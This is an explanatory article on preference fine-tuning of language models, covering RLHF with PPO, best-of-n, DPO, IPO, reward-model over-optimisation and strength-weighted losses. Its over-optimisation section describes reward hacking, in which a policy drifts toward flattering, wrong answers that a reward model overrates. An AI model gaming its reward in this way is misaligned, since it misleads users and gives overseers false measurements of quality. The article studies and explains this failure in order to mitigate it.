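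The reference model matters as much as the utilities. If it writes A only 1% of the time and the other three 33% each, the solution at β = 0.25 writes A 16% of the time instead of 87%. A response the reference model never writes still has zero probability in the solution for any β.

Nobody can apply the formula directly to a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Developers therefore use methods that find the solution, or an approximation of it, using a manageable number of responses.

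### Three ways to get there

In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error against the reward model:

1. The policy writes a response to a prompt.
2. The reward model estimates its utility.
3. The software subtracts β × log(policy probability ÷ reference probability).
4. It raises the probability of responses whose result is above average and lowers that of the others.
5. The process repeats with new responses from the updated policy.

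At the start of training in the running example, the penalty and the average utility are both zero, so training makes A and B more likely and D less likely. As A becomes more common, its penalty grows. At β = 1, A's utility minus its penalty ends at 1.0 − 0.67 = 0.33. D is now rarer than in the reference model, so its penalty is negative and it ends at −1.5 + 1.83 = 0.33. B and C also end at 0.33, so no response is above average and the policy stops changing.

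PPO, the algorithm most associated with this approach, also limits how much one update can change the policy, typically by removing the incentive to move a probability further once it has changed by a set proportion of its previous value. This keeps a few unusually high rewards from changing the model too abruptly.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the reference model as it is and uses the reward model only to pick one of its n responses. With n = 4 in the running example, the chance that at least one response is A is 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68%. If all possible responses have different estimates and each is individually rare, the KL divergence is

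log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

which is 0.64 for 4 responses, 1.8 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,000. The drawback of best-of-n is that the developer pays for n responses every time someone asks a question.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the rearranged formula above, which expresses a response's utility through the policy's own probabilities. The awkward term β × log Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we take the gap:

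gap = β × log(π(preferred) ÷ ref(preferred)) − β × log(π(other) ÷ ref(other))

DPO puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the policy to make the labels as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log logistic(gap), as it is for a reward model. In the row for β = 1, A is 1.95 times as likely as under the reference model and B is 1.18 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.67 and 0.17, and their difference is the utility gap of 0.5.

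Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every gap is zero. For each labeled pair, the software computes the probabilities of the two responses under both models, then changes the policy to widen the gap in favour of the preferred response. The weight β determines how far the policy must move to represent a given preference. For a utility gap of 0.5, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of 1.65 when β is 1 and by a factor of 148 when β is 0.1.

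A single comparison constrains only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. Suppose A's probability falls from 25% to 20% and B's from 25% to 12%. At β = 1 the gap is 0.51, which roughly fits the labels, although the policy now writes A, the better answer, less often. The other 18 percentage points go to other responses, and if no comparison covers them, the labels can't prevent the policy from favoring bad ones. In reinforcement learning, the policy would soon write some of these responses, and the reward model would score them.

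The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so DPO also gives each token an implied reward. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) object that adding up these rewards gives no special weight to the few words that make an answer wrong. They have a language model correct the rejected response, using the preferred one as a guide, and train on the corrected and original versions with extra weight on the tokens that differ. Spoiling the preferred response instead worked notably worse.

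### When the labels are unanimous

Mohammad Azar and colleagues objected that the KL penalty in DPO can stop limiting the policy. If every label favours A over D, the estimated utility gap is infinite. Whatever the value of β, DPO can produce that gap only by reducing D's probability to zero relative to A's.

Labels can be unanimous by chance. The true gap between A and D is 2.5, but 20 labelers will all choose A about 21% of the time. A pair with only one label is always unanimous. In theory, a reward model has the same infinite estimate. But *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises the objection that learning a separate reward function regularises the result in practice, and that DPO loses this regularisation.

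Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the utility in the objective with the probability of beating a response from a fixed policy. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the version in which this fixed policy is the reference model. With a uniform reference model, A's probability of winning is 69%, B's 60%, C's 49% and D's 22%, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. Win probabilities are at most 100%, so even unanimous labels can't outweigh the penalty.

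The loss for each comparison is

(log(π(preferred) ÷ ref(preferred)) − log(π(other) ÷ ref(other)) − 1 ÷ 2β)²

Every label therefore pulls the difference towards a fixed target instead of pushing it up without limit. At β = 1 the target is 0.5, so unanimous labels raise the odds of A against D by a factor of at most 1.65. If labelers prefer A to B 62% of the time, the 38% of labels that favour B pull the other way, and the difference settles at (0.62 − 0.38) × 0.5 = 0.12.

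This has its own drawbacks. Win probabilities lie much closer together than the utilities, so the same β allows much less change. At β = 0.25, IPO's objective gives A 44% of the probability instead of 87%. Because the objective ranks responses by how often they win, it also has the same problems as Borda counts when people disagree.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a fixed target may also be too small to correct the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes D ten times as often as A. At β = 1, a policy that fits the label perfectly still writes D six times as often as A. The developer would need a β below about 0.22 to reverse the order. Any penalty that works has this drawback, because it is meant to keep the policy near the reference model.

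According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Azar and colleagues showed in a small synthetic choice problem that DPO can overfit where IPO doesn't. The result shows how the overfitting can happen, but not how much it matters in practice, because language models share their parameters across millions of responses and developers usually stop training early.

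### The founding experiments

Three sets of experiments at OpenAI established reinforcement learning from comparisons as a way to train language models. In 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* began with a simulated labeler, a program that judged whether a text sounded positive. When the policy was allowed to move further from its starting point, it earned a higher reward but produced less natural text, the trade-off that β controls.

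The researchers then used human labels to teach a model to continue stories in a positive or physically descriptive style, which took about 5,000 comparisons. People preferred the positive continuations to those of a policy trained on the sentiment program's scores. Summarisation was less successful. Models trained on 60,000 comparisons mostly learned which sentences to copy from the original, and the researchers called them "smart copiers". Labelers in a hurry may have rewarded copying because it avoids factual mistakes.

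The next year, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* returned to summarisation. Labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts from various policies, and the researchers fine-tuned a language model with PPO and a KL penalty. People preferred the resulting summaries to those written by the original posters in 61% of comparisons, as *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) also reports. The models also beat much larger ones trained only on example summaries, and they summarised news articles nearly as well as people did without training on news. Optimising the reward model produced better summaries than optimising ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary.

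In 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* applied the method to the wide range of requests that customers sent to GPT-3. Labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred answers from an InstructGPT model the same size as GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Part of that margin came from the demonstrations in the first stage, since the original GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions. When the researchers put a few examples in GPT-3's prompt, InstructGPT's win rate fell to about 71%.

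### When the policy exploits the reward model

In all of these experiments, the policy maximised an estimate of what labelers want. Adding a fifth answer, G, to the running example shows what can go wrong. G is long, flattering and wrong, with a true utility of −1.0, but the reward model was trained on few answers like it and estimates its utility as 2.0. The estimates for the other four answers are correct. The reference model writes G 1% of the time and each of the other four equally often.

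| β | Share of G | Average estimated utility | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 66% | 1.63 | −0.34 |

As β falls, the reward model's estimate keeps improving while the true average gets worse, until the policy is worse than the reference model it started from. This is called over-optimisation. A developer who looked only at the estimates would choose the last row.

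Measuring overoptimization precisely with human labels is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) simulated it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true utilities and called them "gold" scores. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the response with the higher score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked both that model's estimates and the gold score.

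The gold score rose at first and then declined. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 and about 150 responses. With 22,000 responses, the divergence is 9 and the gain falls to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results with up to 1,000 responses. The curve then correctly predicted the results with 60,000, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to existing results.

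They propose two mechanisms behind the curves. The first is that choosing responses with high estimated utility also selects for estimates that are too high by chance. If the estimate is the true utility plus an independent error with the same variance, and both are normally distributed, a response estimated to be 2.0 better than average is only 1.0 better on average. This makes the gain smaller than estimated but can't turn it into a loss. Explaining the decline requires another mechanism, such as the one behind answer G, in which the policy moves towards responses unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model gives them higher scores even where extra length no longer helps.

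More data and larger reward models both reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly logarithmically.

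Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it was better to begin with. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between estimated and gold scores.

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the KL penalty helped no more than stopping training earlier would have, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty also widened the gap between the estimated and gold scores at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other experiments.

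KL divergence also can't be used to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, because a policy can change in many ways that affect neither score. When the researchers compared the methods at equal estimated scores, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

The simulation measures how far the reward model departs from the labels, but it leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. If labelers reward flattery, true quality peaks earlier than the gold score does.

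DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and its inventors left open whether it would over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods do. With GPT-4's judgements taken as the truth, their win rates followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but win rates still eventually fell. So a developer using any of these methods should save several versions of the policy during training and have people compare their responses with the reference model's. Four hundred comparisons per version are enough to estimate its win rate to within about 5 percentage points.

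### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the gain in average true utility can't exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of utility among responses, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

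The limit has two parts. First, a policy that stays within K of the reference model can favor better responses only to a limited degree, however good its information. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. If utilities follow a bell curve, this number limits how far above average the best relevant response is likely to be. With p = 0.001, the second limit is 2.9σ for 30,000 comparisons and 3.6σ for 300,000, so ten times the data raises it by a quarter.

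The rule also suggests that the policy's allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times the data justifies about 2.3 more nats. A larger increase risks over-optimisation, while a smaller one leaves some of the new information unused. The theory doesn't determine the starting value, because p is unknown. It also assumes that one response's utility gives no information about any other's, whereas reward models work by generalising between similar responses.

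To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the ground truth. They had it label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts from Arena, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. They used each trained model to choose among up to 8,192 responses to 128 new prompts. They also tried weighting each response by exp(estimated utility ÷ β), which applies the solution of the KL-penalised objective directly to a sample.

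For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and it did very slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The overall pattern remained when noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

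There are reasons to expect less in practice. Aouad and colleagues found the best n for each reward model by looking at the true scores, which a developer can't do. They added comparisons by adding prompts, so the results don't separate the value of more labels from the value of more varied prompts. They didn't train policies or use human labels, and they name both as next steps.

### Choosing a route and refreshing the data

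Reinforcement learning, DPO and a weighted sample all aim at the same solution, so the choice depends on how each uses limited data. A reward model can score any new response, including ones to prompts that nobody labeled, as in InstructGPT's last stage. DPO learns only from the responses in the comparisons, but it is simpler because the developer doesn't have to train a second network or generate text during training.

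*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reported that DPO matched or beat PPO-based methods with almost no tuning. More recent experiments tend to improve either DPO or PPO-based training without comparing the two. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik and colleagues varied the reward model and always trained with PPO. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser varied the DPO loss and kept the comparisons fixed. Their ordinary DPO policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, beat its starting model 59% of the time according to a reward model. Neither study shows which method would have made better use of the same labels. Showing that would require an experiment that gives both methods the same starting model, labels and tuning effort, and has people judge the results.

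The age of the comparisons may matter more than the fine-tuning method. As a policy improves, it stops writing the kinds of responses that labelers first compared. Suppose most of the comparisons involve response D. Once the policy has stopped writing D, these labels can't help it choose between A and B, and a reward model trained on them may be unreliable for that choice. New comparisons of the policy's current responses address this problem.

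Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict that dividing training into k rounds, with new comparisons and a new reward model for each, would add a gain of b × d × log k. Four rounds instead of one would add 1.39 × b × d. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that the constants stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. The predicted gain comes entirely from postponing the decline, not from reducing lucky errors.

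More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, but only indirectly. Razin and colleagues' reward model was more accurate on the policy's responses after training on such responses than after training on a public dataset, and Oh and colleagues gained little from choosing carefully among fresh pairs. Neither experiment compared a final policy trained on fresh human comparisons with one trained on a fixed set that cost the same. A developer with a fixed budget could save half of it for comparing responses from the partly trained policy.

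### Losses that use the strength of a preference

Plain DPO treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. As in reward-model training, a developer can instead require a wider gap for a stronger preference, with the loss

−log logistic(gap − τ × strength)

where strength is 1, 2 or 3 and τ sets how much each step counts. With a τ of 0.5 and a gap of 1.0, the loss is 0.47 if the labeler said "slightly better" and 0.97 if she said "much better", so training pushes harder on the second pair.

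This works only if strength labels mean something. Khorasani and colleagues checked this on HelpSteer3. They set aside one person's judgement of a pair, kept the cases in which the others all preferred the same response, and asked whether the person they had set aside agreed. On one part of the data, this gave 7,165 judgements:

| Average strength among the others | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 96.35% |
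| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 100% |

The difference is statistically clear, but HelpSteer3's filter against widely differing judgements may explain much of it. If two people call the first response "much better" and a third prefers the second, the filter would probably remove the comparison. It could keep a comparison where two people say "slightly better" and a third slightly prefers the other response, because those judgements are much closer together. An audit of the unfiltered judgements would be more informative.

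Data without this filter give weaker support. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on strong preferences because slight ones seemed too inconsistent in the small retest.

Labelers may also use the grades differently. *ResponseRank* therefore ranks preferences from weak to strong only within groups, such as the judgements of a single labeler. The method can also estimate strength from how quickly a labeler answers or how many labelers agree. In one dataset, however, the recorded time included writing justifications, so a slow answer didn't necessarily mean a weak preference.

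Khorasani and colleagues' own method adds two adjustments to the loss above. It divides the result by a scale for each prompt, between 0.5 and 2, so that prompts with a larger scale have less influence near the required gap. A small network learns this scale with the help of five preliminary policies. The full version also divides the log of each probability ratio by the response's length in tokens. They trained two Llama models on 36,299 HelpSteer3 comparisons and had a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, judge the results against ordinary DPO on 800 prompts:

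| Loss | Win rate against DPO, 1B model | Win rate against DPO, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Strength only | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| ODPO, another strength-based loss | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| SimPO, which adjusts for length but ignores strength | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Strength and prompt scale | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Strength, prompt scale and length | 61.5% | 65.3% |

Each figure is uncertain by about 3.5 points, so strength alone made little or no difference, and on the larger model SimPO did better without it. Removing the prompt scale from the full method lowered its win rate on the larger model from 65.3% to 56.6%, so the gain seems to come from combining strength with the prompt scale.

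The prompt scale is meant to reflect how noisy the labels for a prompt are, but it is unclear what it measures. Of the 22,756 prompts in the training data, 22,112 have only one pair of responses, and one pair isn't enough to distinguish a noisy prompt from a small utility gap. The researchers acknowledge that the scale may also absorb other errors of the preliminary policies.

The results come from one random seed, and the judge was a reward model, which may share biases with the losses being compared. The researchers also didn't fully retune the competing methods, which may have put them at a disadvantage. For example, β-DPO won only 9% of its comparisons on the larger model and wrote responses more than twice as long as DPO's, which suggests that its settings didn't suit the task. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 as the judge and a correction for length, the full method beat GPT-4-Turbo's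 answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. The full method therefore still did better than DPO with a different judge, but SimPO no longer did.
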